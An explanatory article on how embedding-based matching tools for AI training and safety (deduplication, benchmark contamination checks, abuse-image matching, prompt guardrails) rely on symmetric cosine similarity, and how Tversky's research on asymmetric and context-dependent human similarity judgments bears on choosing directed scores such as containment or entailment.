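# Asymmetric similarity and embedding-based safety tools

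## How a matching tool turns two texts into a decision

A matching tool compares a new item, the candidate item, with a collection of stored reference items and acts when the candidate is close enough to any of them. AI developers run such tools over text, code and images to remove repeated documents before training a model, find test questions that have leaked into the training data, catch known abuse images, and stop dangerous prompts before a model answers them. Many of these tools reduce the comparison to a single number, often cosine similarity, which is the same whichever item comes first.

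### One document, step by step

Suppose a developer wants to train a model on a long web tutorial on Python, then test it on MBPP, a benchmark (a standard test set) of short Python exercises. One exercise is to write a function that flattens a nested list, turning a list of lists into one plain list. If the tutorial covers that exercise, the test score will partly measure what the model has already seen. So the tutorial is the candidate, and the MBPP exercises are the reference items.

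The tutorial is too long to compare in one piece. The models used for the comparison limit how much text they accept at a time, and Baidya (2026) warns in *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* that they silently discard the excess. A model with a limit of 512 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) takes in only the first few hundred words of a long document. If the passage on nested lists comes later than that, the tool never compares it with anything. The developer therefore splits the tutorial into chunks. Cutting at a fixed length is simplest but can split an explanation. Overlapping the chunks makes that less likely but takes some extra storage. Chunks can also be too small. In Baidya's search tests, quality collapsed for every model when chunks were below roughly 16 tokens.

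Next, an embedding model turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers assigned so that related items lie close together. The model first computes a list of numbers for every token, taking the surrounding tokens into account, and then combines these lists, often by plain averaging, into one for the whole chunk. OpenAI's developer guide *Vector embeddings* gives default lengths of 1,536 numbers for the company's smaller third-generation model and 3,072 for the larger one. Which items count as related depends on how the developer trained the model. A model trained to place paraphrases close together may not place a question near its answer, since the two share so few words.

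The tool then scores chunks against exercises and keeps the top k, the k highest-scoring matches for each item it searches from. Comparing every pair is slow with millions of stored embeddings, so many systems use approximate nearest-neighbour search, which uses an index to check only a promising subset and occasionally misses a true neighbour. Comparing every pair is still possible for a one-off audit. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) embedded about 260GB of the training text behind the open model Olmo 3, which took two days on eight high-end GPUs, and scored every benchmark item against all of it.

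The choice of k can greatly change how many duplicates a search finds. Spiesberger and colleagues looked for semantic duplicates, training items with the same substance as a test item in different words. On CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems, the closest match was a semantic duplicate for only 28.4% of the problems, but 75.9% had one among their top 100 matches.

The top-k list also depends on which text the search starts from, even though a pair's score is the same in both directions. An exercise can be among the ten nearest to a tutorial chunk while the chunk is far outside the exercise's own top ten, because a thousand other chunks are closer to the exercise. The ranking can therefore be asymmetric, but this reflects how crowded the space around each text is, and the developer can't use it to tell which text covers the other.

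A top-k list always has k entries, even if none are relevant. For MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning puzzles told as stories, the best match in the Olmo text scored around 0.4, and the team found no duplicates when they read through the matches. To separate real matches from entries that merely rank highest, the tool uses a threshold and declares a match only when the score is at or above it.

Published thresholds vary widely. *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (Ravaut, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes Open-Platypus, a 2023 dataset whose makers removed test questions that scored above 0.80 against any training item. An assistant for railway engineers, described in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Support Railways Engineering Tasks* (2026), uses cutoffs of 0.3 and 0.5. These figures come from different tasks and kinds of text, so any cutoff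 borrowed for a new tool should be tested there first. Ravaut and colleagues identify the need to choose a threshold as the limitation of embedding methods.

Last, the tool acts, for example by deleting the chunk, blocking a prompt or filing a report. It may also hand the pair to a person or to a second-stage judge, a slower model that reads both items together. Spiesberger and colleagues used such a judge because two problems can have a high cosine without sharing an algorithm. Even when the cosine was above 0.8, the judge accepted only 60–85% of the pairs they sampled.

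### Cosine similarity by hand

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. Real ones have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to see how it works. Suppose the tutorial chunk has the embedding a = (3, 4) and the exercise has b = (8, 6). The formula is

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂) / (|a| × |b|)

where |a| is the length of a. The top line is 3×8 + 4×6 = 48. By Pythagoras, the lengths are √(9 + 16) = 5 and √(64 + 36) = 10. The cosine is 48 / 50 = 0.96, which corresponds to an angle of about 16 degrees.

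Swapping the two lists gives 8×3 + 6×4 = 48 on the top line and 10×5 = 50 on the bottom, so the answer is again 0.96. The order doesn't matter because 3×8 equals 8×3, and the same holds for every term in a list of 3,072 numbers. Cosine is therefore a symmetric score, meaning s(a, b) = s(b, a) for every pair. A directed score can change when the two items swap places.

Length doesn't affect the cosine either. Halving b to (4, 3) gives 24 / 25, which is still 0.96. The cosine depends only on the directions of the arrows, and it is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at a right angle and −1 when they point in opposite directions. OpenAI scales its embeddings to length 1, so the top line of the fraction alone gives the cosine.

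The cosine of two embeddings is the same in either order, but a developer can make the order of the texts matter when creating the embeddings. Google's *Embeddings*, the guide to its Gemini embedding models, tells developers to put one label in front of a search query and a different one in front of a document before embedding them. If the two texts swap roles, each gets the other's label, so both embeddings can change, and so can the cosine. For clustering or comparing sentences, Google recommends the same format for both texts, so their order makes no difference.

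Practitioners call the search case "asymmetric", which is easy to misread. Baidya defines an asymmetric task as one where the two texts differ substantially in length, structure and wording, like a short question and the long passage that answers it. The different labels help the model match texts despite these differences, but the cosine still doesn't test whether one text covers the other.

### Counting shared words instead

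An older family of tools counts the features two items share instead of using embeddings. The features can be as simple as words. For example, the instruction "flatten this nested list" has four distinct words, and "flatten a nested list, then sort it by size" has nine. They share three (flatten, nested, list) and contain ten distinct words in total.

Jaccard similarity is the number of features two items share divided by the number found in either item, here 3/10 = 0.3. It is symmetric because neither count depends on the order of the items. Containment is directed: it is the share of one item's features that also occur in the other. Three of the short instruction's four words occur in the long one, so the containment of short in long is 0.75. Only three of the long one's nine words occur in the short one, so the containment of long in short is 0.33. Jaccard similarity gives one value for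 the pair, so it doesn't show that the long instruction contains most of the short one's words but consists mostly of other words.

Both measures were used on web pages long before language models. In 1997, Broder's *On the resemblance and containment of documents* defined them for sets of "shingles", runs of consecutive words, so that word order can affect the score. (Broder calls Jaccard similarity "resemblance".) One of the paper's examples compares "a rose is a rose is a rose" with "a rose is a flower which is a rose". Counting each distinct shingle once, the resemblance is 60% for single words, 50% for pairs and about 43% for runs of three. Under Broder's containment formula, the first sentence is 100% contained in the second at all three lengths, although the full sentence never appears there. With runs of four words, containment drops to a third. So 100% containment does not guarantee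 a verbatim copy, and the developer has to choose the run length carefully.

Broder also worked out how to estimate both measures from a small sample of each document. Resemblance, the symmetric measure, needs only a sample of fixed size. Containment needs a sample that grows with the document, or a workaround that becomes unreliable when a very short text sits inside a much longer one. This is a practical reason to prefer resemblance when comparing tens of millions of web pages, even when containment is the relation of interest.

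### Four uses, and what a mistake costs

Near-duplicate filtering looks for documents that are copies of others with small changes. The reference item is a document already in the training set, and the candidate is the next document to be checked. A false match deletes text the model could have learned something new from, while a missed match means the model trains on the same material again.

Contamination checks compare benchmark questions (reference) with training text (candidate), as in the tutorial example. A false match removes some usable training data, while a missed match inflates the test score and leads the developer to overestimate the model's capabilities.

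For harmful-content matching, the reference is a known illegal file, usually stored as a hash (a short code computed from the file), and the candidate is an upload or an image scraped from the web. A miss leaves abuse material in circulation or in a training set, while a false match can remove a lawful picture or send an unfounded report to the authorities. Amazon (2026) wrote to US Senator Charles Grassley that in 2025 it had flagged and reported 1,098,047 items of possible child abuse material found while scanning public web data for AI training. Human reviewers later confirmed 4,376 of them, about one in 250, and the company retracted the rest. The company said it "intentionally" used an "over-inclusive threshold", according to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*. According to Amazon's transparency report for the year, it had scanned billions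 of items, so it falsely flagged fewer than one in a thousand. When the target material is rare, even a low error rate can make most flags false.

Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026) deal with intimate images shared without consent. They recommend that online services in Britain balance precision (the share of flagged items that are real matches) against recall (the share of real matches that the tool flags), record how they chose the balance, and review that balance at least every six months.

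A guardrail is a filter that checks a model's inputs or outputs and blocks or flags some of them. A retrieval-based guardrail compares a candidate, which is the user's prompt or the model's reply, with reference items, which are stored examples or documents. If the stored examples are harmful prompts, a false match blocks a legitimate user and a missed match lets a dangerous request through. The railway assistant instead uses passages from the engineering documents as references and accepts text that matches them. It rejects a question whose average cosine with the retrieved passages is below 0.3, or an answer whose average is below 0.5. A false match therefore lets an off-topic question through, and a missed match blocks an engineer's legitimate question.

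Some guardrails use embeddings without comparing pairs of texts. In *Reflex-Guard*, Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026) built a filter that, in most versions, uses a small classifier to turn the prompt's embedding into a probability of harm. These versions block prompts at 0.25 or above. This threshold is a probability rather than a cosine, but it involves the same trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms. To catch one family of attacks, which breaks up a harmful request and hides it in a harmless template, they had to lower the threshold to 0.03, which they say may raise more false alarms.

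### What the number leaves out

Suppose the tutorial teaches a routine for flattening lists nested to any depth, while the exercise involves only lists nested one level deep. A model that has learned the general routine can do the exercise, but one that has learned only the one-level method may well fail on the general problem. The general task subsumes the simpler one, meaning that being able to solve the first is enough to solve the second. Spiesberger and colleagues include subsumption in their definition of a duplicate: a training item duplicates a test item if learning to solve the training item is enough to solve the test item. Subsumption runs one way, but the cosine between the two embeddings is the same in both directions.

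A separate difficulty is that whether two texts should match depends on the tool's purpose. One of the training texts found for the list-flattening exercise solves it with a recursive function, whereas the benchmark's own solution uses a stack. A contamination check should count this pair as a match, but a near-duplicate filter should not, because the code is different and neither text is a copy of the other. Any given embedding model, however, gives the pair only one cosine similarity. Setting a different threshold for each purpose helps up to a point, but it cannot change how the pairs rank relative to each other.

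Sometimes neither text contains the information needed to make the decision. A nurse and someone planning a murder may ask about the lethal dose of a common painkiller in exactly the same words, and a directed score would distinguish them no better than a symmetric one.

Unlike cosine scores, people's judgments of similarity can shift with the order of the two items and with the other items being considered, as the psychologist Amos Tversky found in the 1970s. That alone doesn't make cosine the wrong score for a filter, which has to detect a particular relation whether or not it matches anyone's sense of likeness. But when that relation has a direction or depends on a purpose, the score does not reflect this, and the question is what the tool loses and in which of the four uses.

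## How people judge similarity: direction and context

In the 1970s most psychologists modelled similarity much as embedding tools do now, representing each object as a point in a space and placing similar objects close together. Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, argued that people don't judge countries, faces or personalities that way. He proposed that they compare lists of features, and that the order of the comparison can change the answer. His experiments supported this proposal, but the effects were small, and later researchers have had trouble finding the order effect in people's ratings.

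### What a distance assumes

A distance δ gives every pair of points a number that is zero or more, and it has to obey three axioms:

- Minimality: δ(a,b) ≥ δ(a,a) = 0. Every object is at distance zero from itself, and nothing is closer to it than that.
- Symmetry: δ(a,b) = δ(b,a).
- Triangle inequality: δ(a,b) + δ(b,c) ≥ δ(a,c). Going from a to c by way of b is never shorter than going directly.

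Tversky objected to each axiom. Minimality implies that all objects are equally similar to themselves. But when people see two identical items and have to say "same" or "different", their accuracy depends on the item. In some recognition experiments, people mistake an object for one particular other object more often than they identify it correctly. These results count against minimality only if such error rates measure similarity, and Tversky called the axiom just "somewhat problematic".

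Tversky called symmetry "apparently false". A statement like "a is like b" has a subject, a, and a referent, b, and people don't treat the two positions as interchangeable. They say that a son resembles his father and that an ellipse is like a circle, but rarely the reverse. When both orders make sense, their meanings can differ. "A man is like a tree" suggests that the man has roots, while "a tree is like a man" suggests that the tree has a life history.

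Against the triangle inequality, Tversky adapted an example from William James. Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are near each other, and Cuba was similar to Russia because of its politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all, because Cuba resembles the two countries in different respects. *REFRESH*, a later model of how people weigh different dimensions, has the same pattern with simple stimuli, in which one item matches a second on one dimension and a third on another, while the second and third match on neither. For example, a red square has the same color as a red circle and the same shape as a blue square, but the red circle and the blue square differ in both. Tversky admitted that such examples don't strictly refute the axiom, because ratings have no natural zero, and adding a large enough constant to every dissimilarity always makes the inequality hold.

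Cosine similarity has all three properties in some form. It is symmetric, it is always 1 between an embedding and itself, and the angles between embeddings obey the triangle inequality. Suppose an embedding model gives Jamaica and Cuba a cosine of 0.9, and Cuba and Russia the same. Each pair is then about 26 degrees apart, so Jamaica and Russia can be at most about 52 degrees apart. The model must therefore make them fairly similar too, with a cosine of at least 0.62.

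### The contrast model

In Tversky's alternative, each object is a set of features. Let A be the set for object a and B the set for object b. He assumed that similarity depends only on the features they share (A∩B), the features only a has (A−B), and the features only b has (B−A). He also assumed that similarity increases when the objects gain a shared feature or lose one that only one of them has. For example, if each stroke of a block letter is a feature, E is more like F than like I because E and F share more strokes. The letter I is more like F than like E because F has fewer strokes that I lacks.

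He also assumed independence, roughly that the combined effect of any two of these parts on the ranking of pairs doesn't depend on the level of the third. With two more technical assumptions, he proved that one formula can reproduce the whole ranking:

S(a,b) = θf(A∩B) − αf(A−B) − βf(B−A)

This is the contrast model. The function f measures how salient a set of features is, which can depend on factors such as their intensity, familiarity and how much information they carry. The weights θ, α and β are zero or more and depend on the task. If only θ is above zero, people are judging by the features the objects share. If θ is zero and α and β are equal, they are judging by the features that differ.

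Tversky also gave a version that always lies between 0 and 1, the ratio model:

S(a,b) = f(A∩B) / [f(A∩B) + αf(A−B) + βf(B−A)]

Both word-counting measures that Broder used on web pages are special cases of Tversky's ratio model if f counts features. Setting α = β = 1 gives Jaccard similarity, and setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives the containment of a in b. The weights determine whether the score is symmetric or directed.

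### When order should matter

Neither formula is asymmetric by itself. Tversky got asymmetry by adding the focusing hypothesis: someone asked how similar a is to b pays more attention to the subject, a, so a's own features reduce the similarity more than b's do. In the formula, α is greater than β. Subtracting the similarity of b to a from the similarity of a to b makes the shared features cancel, which leaves

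S(a,b) − S(b,a) = (α − β) × [f(B−A) − f(A−B)]

The difference is zero if α = β, or if the two objects' own features are equally salient. Tversky expected α = β when the question is "how similar are a and b to each other?", since that wording treats both objects alike. If the question is directional and b has more salient features of its own, then a is more similar to b than b is to a. A variant should therefore be more similar to its prototype than the prototype is to the variant.

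Tversky and Gati (1978), in *Studies of Similarity*, illustrated this with a toy train and a real one. Suppose the two share six equally salient features, the toy has two of its own and the real train has five. Let θ = 1, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2 (made-up values that satisfy the focusing hypothesis). Then

toy to real: 6 − 0.8×2 − 0.2×5 = 3.4

real to toy: 6 − 0.8×5 − 0.2×2 = 1.6

The gap of 1.8 equals (0.8 − 0.2) × (5 − 2), as expected from the subtraction. With the same α and β, the ratio model gives 0.70 and 0.58 in the two directions. With α = β = 0.5, the contrast model gives 2.5 in both directions.

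### Testing the order effect

Tversky and Itamar Gati tested this with 21 pairs of countries in which one was clearly more prominent, such as Belgium and Luxembourg. They first asked 69 Israeli college students which of two sentences they would rather use for each pair. Sixty-six preferred "North Korea is similar to Red China" to the reverse, and for each of the 21 pairs, most students put the more prominent country second.

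This shows how people prefer to phrase a comparison, which could reflect language use rather than perceived similarity. So Tversky and Gati asked two new groups of 77 students to rate the same pairs on a 20-point scale, with the countries in opposite orders. Ratings were higher on average when the prominent country came second. They reported a difference of 0.42 points, which was small but statistically significant. China's similarity to North Korea got an average rating of 13.13, and North Korea's similarity to China about 14.2. Some pairs showed the opposite pattern. For example, students rated Japan as more similar to the Philippines than the Philippines to Japan. When two groups of 23 judged difference instead, they rated the prominent country as more different from the other country than the reverse, by an average of 0.63 points.

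Tversky also had evidence from mistakes, which leave less room than ratings for people to interpret the question differently. He and Yoav Cohen showed 32 people pairs of block letters, one after the other, for about a millisecond each on a noisy screen, and asked whether the letters were the same. In each block of trials, one letter served as a standard that the participants knew in advance. The analysis covered 19 pairs in which one letter contains all the strokes of the other, as E contains F. People wrongly answered "same" 17.1% of the time when the standard was the fuller letter and 12.4% of the time when it was the simpler one. Because nobody had to name a letter, a habit of guessing some letters more than others can't explain the result.

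The letter experiment is probably the closest of these to what a matching tool does, because one item contains the other. Belgium, by contrast, is more prominent than Luxembourg but doesn't contain it.

Tversky also reanalysed data that Ernst Rothkopf had published in 1957. Rothkopf had played pairs of Morse code signals to 598 people and asked if they were the same. Among 555 comparisons between signals of different lengths, "same" answers were more common with the shorter signal first in 336 cases and with the longer one first in 181. The average gap was 3.3 percentage points, and it rose to 4.7 when the short signal was a subsequence of the long one. A later data set of three-tone signals had a gap of 5.9 points. These large samples clearly show that order matters. But Rothkopf's listeners had no standard, so the design didn't determine which signal was the subject. Tversky inferred from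 the direction of the asymmetry that it was the first one. That inference assumes the focusing hypothesis, so the Morse data can't confirm it.

Eleanor Rosch, in experiments published in 1975, found a similar asymmetry for prototypes. She used colours, line orientations and numbers, with prototypes such as pure red, vertical lines and multiples of ten. Her participants preferred "103 is virtually 100" to "100 is virtually 103". She also fixed one item at the centre of a semicircular board and asked people to place another at a distance that matched how far apart the two felt. They placed the items closer together when the prototype was the fixed one. Rosch thought this was due to the special role prototypes play in thinking. Tversky thought it was because prototypes are more salient, and his account also predicts asymmetries between two non-prototypes, such as a mildly and a badly distorted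 version of the same shape.

Even Tversky didn't want to abandon the assumption of symmetry. He wrote that symmetry seems to hold in many contexts and "serves as a useful approximation in many others". He and Gati compared assuming symmetry to the way surveyors use flat geometry for short distances even though they know the earth is round.

### The other items in view

Tversky's second finding concerns context, and here the individual examples are much more dramatic. Students saw a target country with three others below it and chose the one most similar to the target. Each of two groups of 35 saw one version of every set, and the versions differed in a single country. For Austria, the choices were:

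| Choices offered | Sweden | Hungary | Third country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden, Hungary, Poland | 49% | 36% | Poland 15% |
| Sweden, Hungary, Norway | 14% | 60% | Norway 26% |

Replacing Poland with Norway made Hungary the most common choice. Tversky's diagnosticity hypothesis is that people sort the options into groups, and the features that define those groups become more salient. With Poland on the list, Poland and Hungary go together as communist countries, leaving Austria with Sweden. With Norway on the list, the two Scandinavian countries go together, leaving Austria with Hungary. When Tversky asked other students to split the four countries into two pairs, 60% paired Austria with Sweden in the set with Poland, and 96% paired it with Hungary in the set with Norway.

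Tversky and Gati found an even bigger reversal when they asked which country was most similar to both Portugal and Spain. When the choices were France, Argentina and Brazil, 45% chose France and 14% chose Brazil. When Belgium replaced Argentina, 18% chose France and 68% chose Brazil.

However, some of this is probably vote-splitting. *Similarity, Confusability, and the Density Hypothesis* (Corter, 1987) describes a well-known pattern in choice experiments, where adding an option takes more choices away from similar options than from dissimilar ones. Norway would take votes from Sweden even if nobody's view of Austria had changed. Sweden lost 35 percentage points and Norway got 26, which leaves 9 for a change in perceived similarity. For Portugal and Spain, Brazil would have reached 55% if it had taken all of Argentina's votes, but it got 68%, which leaves 13 points. These remainders amount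 to a few people in each group. Across all 20 sets in the experiment with Austria, replacing one country shifted choices by an average of 9 points in the predicted direction, before correcting for vote-splitting.

Another experiment by Tversky and Gati avoids the problem by using ratings. Students rated the similarity of pairs of neighbouring countries, in lists that were either all from Europe, all from the Americas, or half and half. Being European distinguishes countries only in a mixed list, so it should make European pairs seem more alike there. On average, pairs scored 0.57 points higher on the 20-point scale in the mixed lists. Scores rose for 11 of the 16 pairs, but the score for Sweden and Norway fell from 17.09 to 15.03. So context seems to affect similarity itself, but by much less than the Austria example suggests.

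Cosine similarity has no such context effect. Adding Norway to a database doesn't change the cosine between Austria and Sweden, although it may move Sweden down the list of Austria's nearest neighbours. This stability is an advantage for a filter that has to give the same result for the same pair every time.

Judgments also depend on whether people are asked about similarity or difference. The two answers are usually almost opposite. When Tversky's students rated the 21 country pairs for both, the correlation was −0.98. But Tversky suspected that people look more at shared features when judging similarity and more at distinctive ones when judging difference. If so, people could choose a well-known pair as both more similar and more different than a lesser-known pair, because they know more features of both kinds. Of the students asked which pair was more similar, 67% chose West and East Germany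 over Ceylon and Nepal. Of those asked which pair was more different, 70% also chose the two Germanys. If the questions were opposites, the two percentages would add up to 100. Over 20 such comparisons, the sum averaged 113.5 and was above 100 in 14.

### Repairing the geometry

Do these results mean that similarity can't be a distance? Several psychologists thought the geometric picture needed only a correction. In 1978 Carol Krumhansl proposed that people make finer distinctions where many items are crowded together, so that items in a dense region look less alike than their distance implies. Corter writes her model as

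d′(x,y) = d(x,y) + αD(x) + βD(y)

where d is the ordinary distance and D measures the density around each item, for example the number of other items within some radius. If people focus on x, then α is greater than β, and x will seem further from y than y from x whenever x is in the denser region. Krumhansl found support for this in Rothkopf's Morse data, the same data that Tversky had used to support his own theory.

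Both theories could account for the same data, which suggested that density is correlated with other properties of the items. In one set of confusions between digits, for example, density had a correlation of 0.77 with the number of shared features. So Corter, Tversky's doctoral student, ran six experiments in which he manipulated density directly. In the first, 51 students rated pairs of ellipses. Two groups saw the same nine ellipses, but one group also saw three near-copies of one of the nine, and the other saw three near-copies of a different one. Krumhansl's model predicts that the near-copies should make the original seem less similar to the other ellipses. They had no significant effect, and the small difference was in the opposite direction.

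Corter found no effect of density in his three rating experiments or his two experiments with same-or-different judgments. He found an effect only when people had to name a briefly shown letter from a set of six. Adding lookalikes of a letter to the set made people less likely to give that letter as a wrong answer, but the density around the letter they had actually seen made no difference. Corter concluded that density affects how people choose a response and has little to do with how similar things seem.

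Robert Nosofsky's defence of geometry, from 1991, has held up better. He argued that much asymmetry comes from properties of individual items, with the similarity between them staying symmetric. Johannesson (1997), in *Modelling Asymmetric Similarity with Prominence*, gives the general form, which Eric Holman had first proposed in 1979:

p(i,j) = F[s(i,j) + r(i) + c(j)]

Here p is the judged closeness of i to j, s is a symmetric similarity, r and c are biases of the individual items, and F is any increasing function. An item might have a high bias because it is familiar or because people like giving it as an answer.

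Tversky's contrast model turns out to have this form too. If f simply adds up over features, then f(A−B) is f(A) − f(A∩B), and the model becomes

S(a,b) = (θ + α + β)f(A∩B) − αf(A) − βf(B)

The first term is symmetric, and each of the others depends on only one item. In the train example, the toy has 8 features in total and the real train has 11. The similarity of toy to real is 2×6 − 0.8×8 − 0.2×11 = 3.4, the same as before. Tversky and Nosofsky can therefore both describe the same ratings, and they differ mostly on whether to call the asymmetric part similarity or bias.

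Johannesson tested a simple model of this kind, with one prominence value per item, on his own data. Six people, nearly all of them colleagues, rated all 72 ordered pairs of nine countries. A model that treats both directions alike had an average error of 0.154, and adding prominence reduced it to 0.043. Some improvement was inevitable because the model has more parameters. He also notes that Nosofsky found cases of asymmetry that item biases can't describe.

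*Rating the similarity of simple perceptual stimuli* (2002) adds some experimental support for the item view. It reports that ratings of simple stimuli became asymmetric just from showing one member of a pair more often than the other. This asymmetry is hard to attribute to one stimulus having a richer set of features, though Tversky counted frequency and familiarity among the sources of salience.

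In the rewritten formula, the direction of the asymmetry depends only on which item has more salient features in total. Luxembourg would be more similar to China than China to Luxembourg, although you can't learn much about either country by studying the other. Containment has the same limitation. If a ten-word coding exercise shares three words with a long gardening manual, the exercise's containment in the manual will always be higher than the manual's containment in the exercise. A containment close to 1 suggests that one text covers another, but a higher score in one direction suggests only that one text is longer. Asymmetry in human judgments is therefore poor evidence about coverage. A developer who added a prominence correction to cosine similarity might match people's ratings better and still not know whether a tutorial answers a benchmark question.

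### Trouble replicating the ratings

Aguilar and Medin (1999), in *Asymmetries of comparison*, set out to extend Tversky's result to more varied lists of items but, to their surprise, couldn't reproduce it. They asked 84 students to rate the similarity of 12 pairs of animals and 12 pairs of countries on a 9-point scale. Other people had already confirmed that one member of each pair was bigger, fiercer or more populous. In the version closest to Tversky's, the animal pairs averaged 4.88 in both directions. The country pairs averaged 5.48 with the prominent country second and 5.39 with it first, but the difference was not reliable.

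Their second experiment used 30 varied pairs, such as zebra and skunk or surgeon and butcher, with 261 students. The ratings again had no systematic asymmetry. One possible reason is that people agreed less on which item was more prominent. On average 70% picked the same one, compared with 92% in Tversky and Gati's study. The order in which people preferred to name the items in a sentence was also only weakly related to which item they called prominent, whereas Tversky's two measures had agreed almost perfectly.

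Order affected what people thought about, but this effect didn't carry over into their similarity ratings. When Aguilar and Medin asked for the features behind each rating, the group listed more distinctive features for the subject than for the referent, as the focusing hypothesis predicts. The averages were 57.1 and 51.1 per pair.

They finally found an asymmetry when the same people rated both directions of each pair, one straight after the other, using 12 pairs with an agreed order of prominence. The average rating was 4.22 when the prominent item came second and 3.97 when it came first. Nine of the 12 pairs went in the predicted direction, close to the 15 of 21 in Tversky's original study. But when they repeated a 1996 experiment by Catrambone, Beike and Neidenthal that had found small asymmetries, the difference was less than a tenth of a point and was not reliable. They concluded that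 asymmetric ratings appear only "under quite circumscribed conditions".

Jarymowicz, Kamińska-Feldman and Szuster (2016), in *The Asymmetry Bias in Me, We–Others Distance Ratings*, call the asymmetry effect apparently universal, citing work on numbers, shapes, countries and comparisons between oneself and others. That seems too strong for similarity ratings, given how often Aguilar and Medin failed to find the effect. There is better evidence for asymmetry in the order in which people prefer to mention two things in a sentence, and in how they confuse briefly shown items, than in their numerical ratings of similarity.

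### Where the features come from

A more basic objection is that Tversky's formula needs a list of features, but he never says how people arrive at one. The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in 1972 that similarity depends too much on one's frame of reference to explain anything. Any two objects are alike in some respects and different in others, so a theorist can fit almost any judgment by choosing the features afterwards. Tversky acknowledged part of this problem. He assumed that an earlier mental process selects the features relevant to the task, and he accepted that any test of his axioms also tests the experimenter's guess about the features.

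Tversky's best answer was an experiment in which other people chose the features. He asked 40 students to list the features of 12 vehicles, from buses to sleds, and had 48 others rate how similar the vehicles were. Counting shared and distinctive features predicted the ratings with a correlation of 0.72. Giving more weight to features that more students mentioned, and less to shared features that many vehicles have, raised the correlation to 0.87. Different people listed the features and rated the vehicles, so the design didn't guarantee the fit. But the experiment treated similarity as symmetric, so it supports feature-matching in general and doesn't test the order effect. Tversky and Gati replied to Goodman that similarity does vary with context, but in a lawful way that experiments can discover.

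Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993), in *Respects for Similarity*, went further and argued that the comparison process determines the respects in which people compare two things. If so, reversing the order could change the features, and the shared features would no longer cancel. In Aguilar and Medin's example, someone comparing North Korea with China may think first of communism, while someone comparing China with North Korea may think of hostility to the United States. The two ratings then rest on different shared features and could end up equal by accident, which might explain why asymmetries are so hard to find. However, when Aguilar and Medin fixed the respect by asking how similar North Korea was to China "with respect to size", the ratings were still virtually identical in both directions, which they acknowledge is a problem for the explanation.

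### Do language models show the order effect?

Language models learn from human writing and are increasingly used to judge whether two texts match, so it matters whether their similarity ratings also depend on order. In *Investigating Context Effects in Similarity Judgements in Large Language Models*, Uprety, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave the 21 country pairs to eight models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and several versions of Llama and Mistral. They used three wordings of the question and four temperatures (the setting that controls how random a model's answers are), for a total of 96 combinations of model, wording and temperature. They counted a combination as human-like if the model gave significantly higher scores when the less prominent country came first, and if its scores for the two directions did not differ significantly when a single prompt asked for both.

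Eight combinations in their results table passed, though the text gives the number as nine. They considered only GPT-4 and Llama 3 8B aligned with human judgments, because those two scored both directions exactly equally when asked for them together. GPT-4 passed at one temperature with the wording closest to Tversky's, and Llama 3 8B passed at two temperatures with a different wording.

This is weak evidence that the models share the human effect. At the usual 5% significance level, about five of 96 results would pass the first test by chance even if order had no effect on any model. Three of the eight combinations also used the wording "how similar are X and Y?", which has no direction. On Tversky's account, people should show no asymmetry with that wording, so an order effect there is not obviously human-like.

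The second test has a bigger problem, because Aguilar and Medin's results conflict with Uprety and colleagues' assumption that people who see both orders together would give both the same score. Aguilar and Medin found an asymmetry only when they asked people for both directions, one right after the other, and only a handful of their participants gave the same ratings both ways. By that standard, the perfect symmetry of GPT-4 and Llama 3 8B makes them less like people.

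All eight models are also several generations old, so the results may not hold for current ones. A developer who uses a language model as a second-stage judge can more easily test that model directly, by running the same pairs in both orders and counting how often the verdict changes. Uprety and colleagues give the example of a shopping assistant, whose answer should be the same whether a customer asks if phone A is similar to phone B or if phone B is similar to phone A. But when a judge has to decide whether one text covers another, the correct answer can change with the order.

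## Deciding whether a task needs a directed score

A developer can check whether order matters before choosing a model or computing any scores. The developer writes one sentence stating what must be true of the two items for the tool to act, then swaps the items and checks whether the sentence is still true. If the swap changes the result for some pair that the tool could realistically receive, the relation has a direction.

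The documentation of Sentence Transformers, a popular open-source library for computing embeddings, includes an informal version of this test. In a search for similar questions, "How to learn Python online?" should find "How to learn Python on the web?", and a developer could swap the query and the stored entries. In a search for answers, "What is Python" should find a paragraph describing the language, and swapping the two usually makes no sense.

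### Swapping the items in five relations

| Relation | A true sentence | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Likeness | "How to learn Python online?" asks the same thing as "How to learn Python on the web?" | Still true |
| Containment | The tutorial includes the full text of the exercise | False |
| Subsumption | Being able to flatten lists of any depth is enough to flatten lists nested one level deep | False |
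| Entailment | If "Ana bought a car" is true, "Ana bought a vehicle" must be true | False |
| Relevance | This paragraph answers the query "What is Python" | Makes no sense |

A directed relation can hold both ways for some pairs. For example, two sentences with the same meaning entail each other. Some researchers define paraphrase as entailment in both directions, although *Paraphrasing, textual entailment, and semantic similarity above word level* (2022) argues that this isn't necessarily right in practice. A developer with a reliable entailment score could therefore test for equivalence by requiring a high score in both directions, but no calculation on a symmetric score will recover the direction of entailment.

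The result of the test depends on how the developer words the sentence, so the sentence should describe the actual decision. For a near-duplicate filter, "these two documents are nearly identical" stays true when the documents are swapped. "Deleting this document loses nothing as long as the other one stays" can become false, because deleting an excerpt loses nothing if the full article stays, but deleting the article loses everything the excerpt leaves out.

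One label can also cover several relations. The judge that Spiesberger and colleagues used accepted a training item as a semantic duplicate if it stated the same task as the test item, stated a task that subsumes it, or supplied the insight needed to solve it. Only the first of these relations still holds when the two items are swapped. *When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?* (2026) calls a task functionally symmetric if the two items being compared can exchange roles.

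### When human judgment is the target

People's judgments of similarity can also change with order, but that is separate from the swap test. In *Semantic Similarity from Natural Language and Ontology Analysis*, Harispe, Ranwez and colleagues (2015) point out that not every measure should imitate people. A measure based on zoologists' classification would not treat sloths and monkeys as similar, even if most people think sloths are monkeys.

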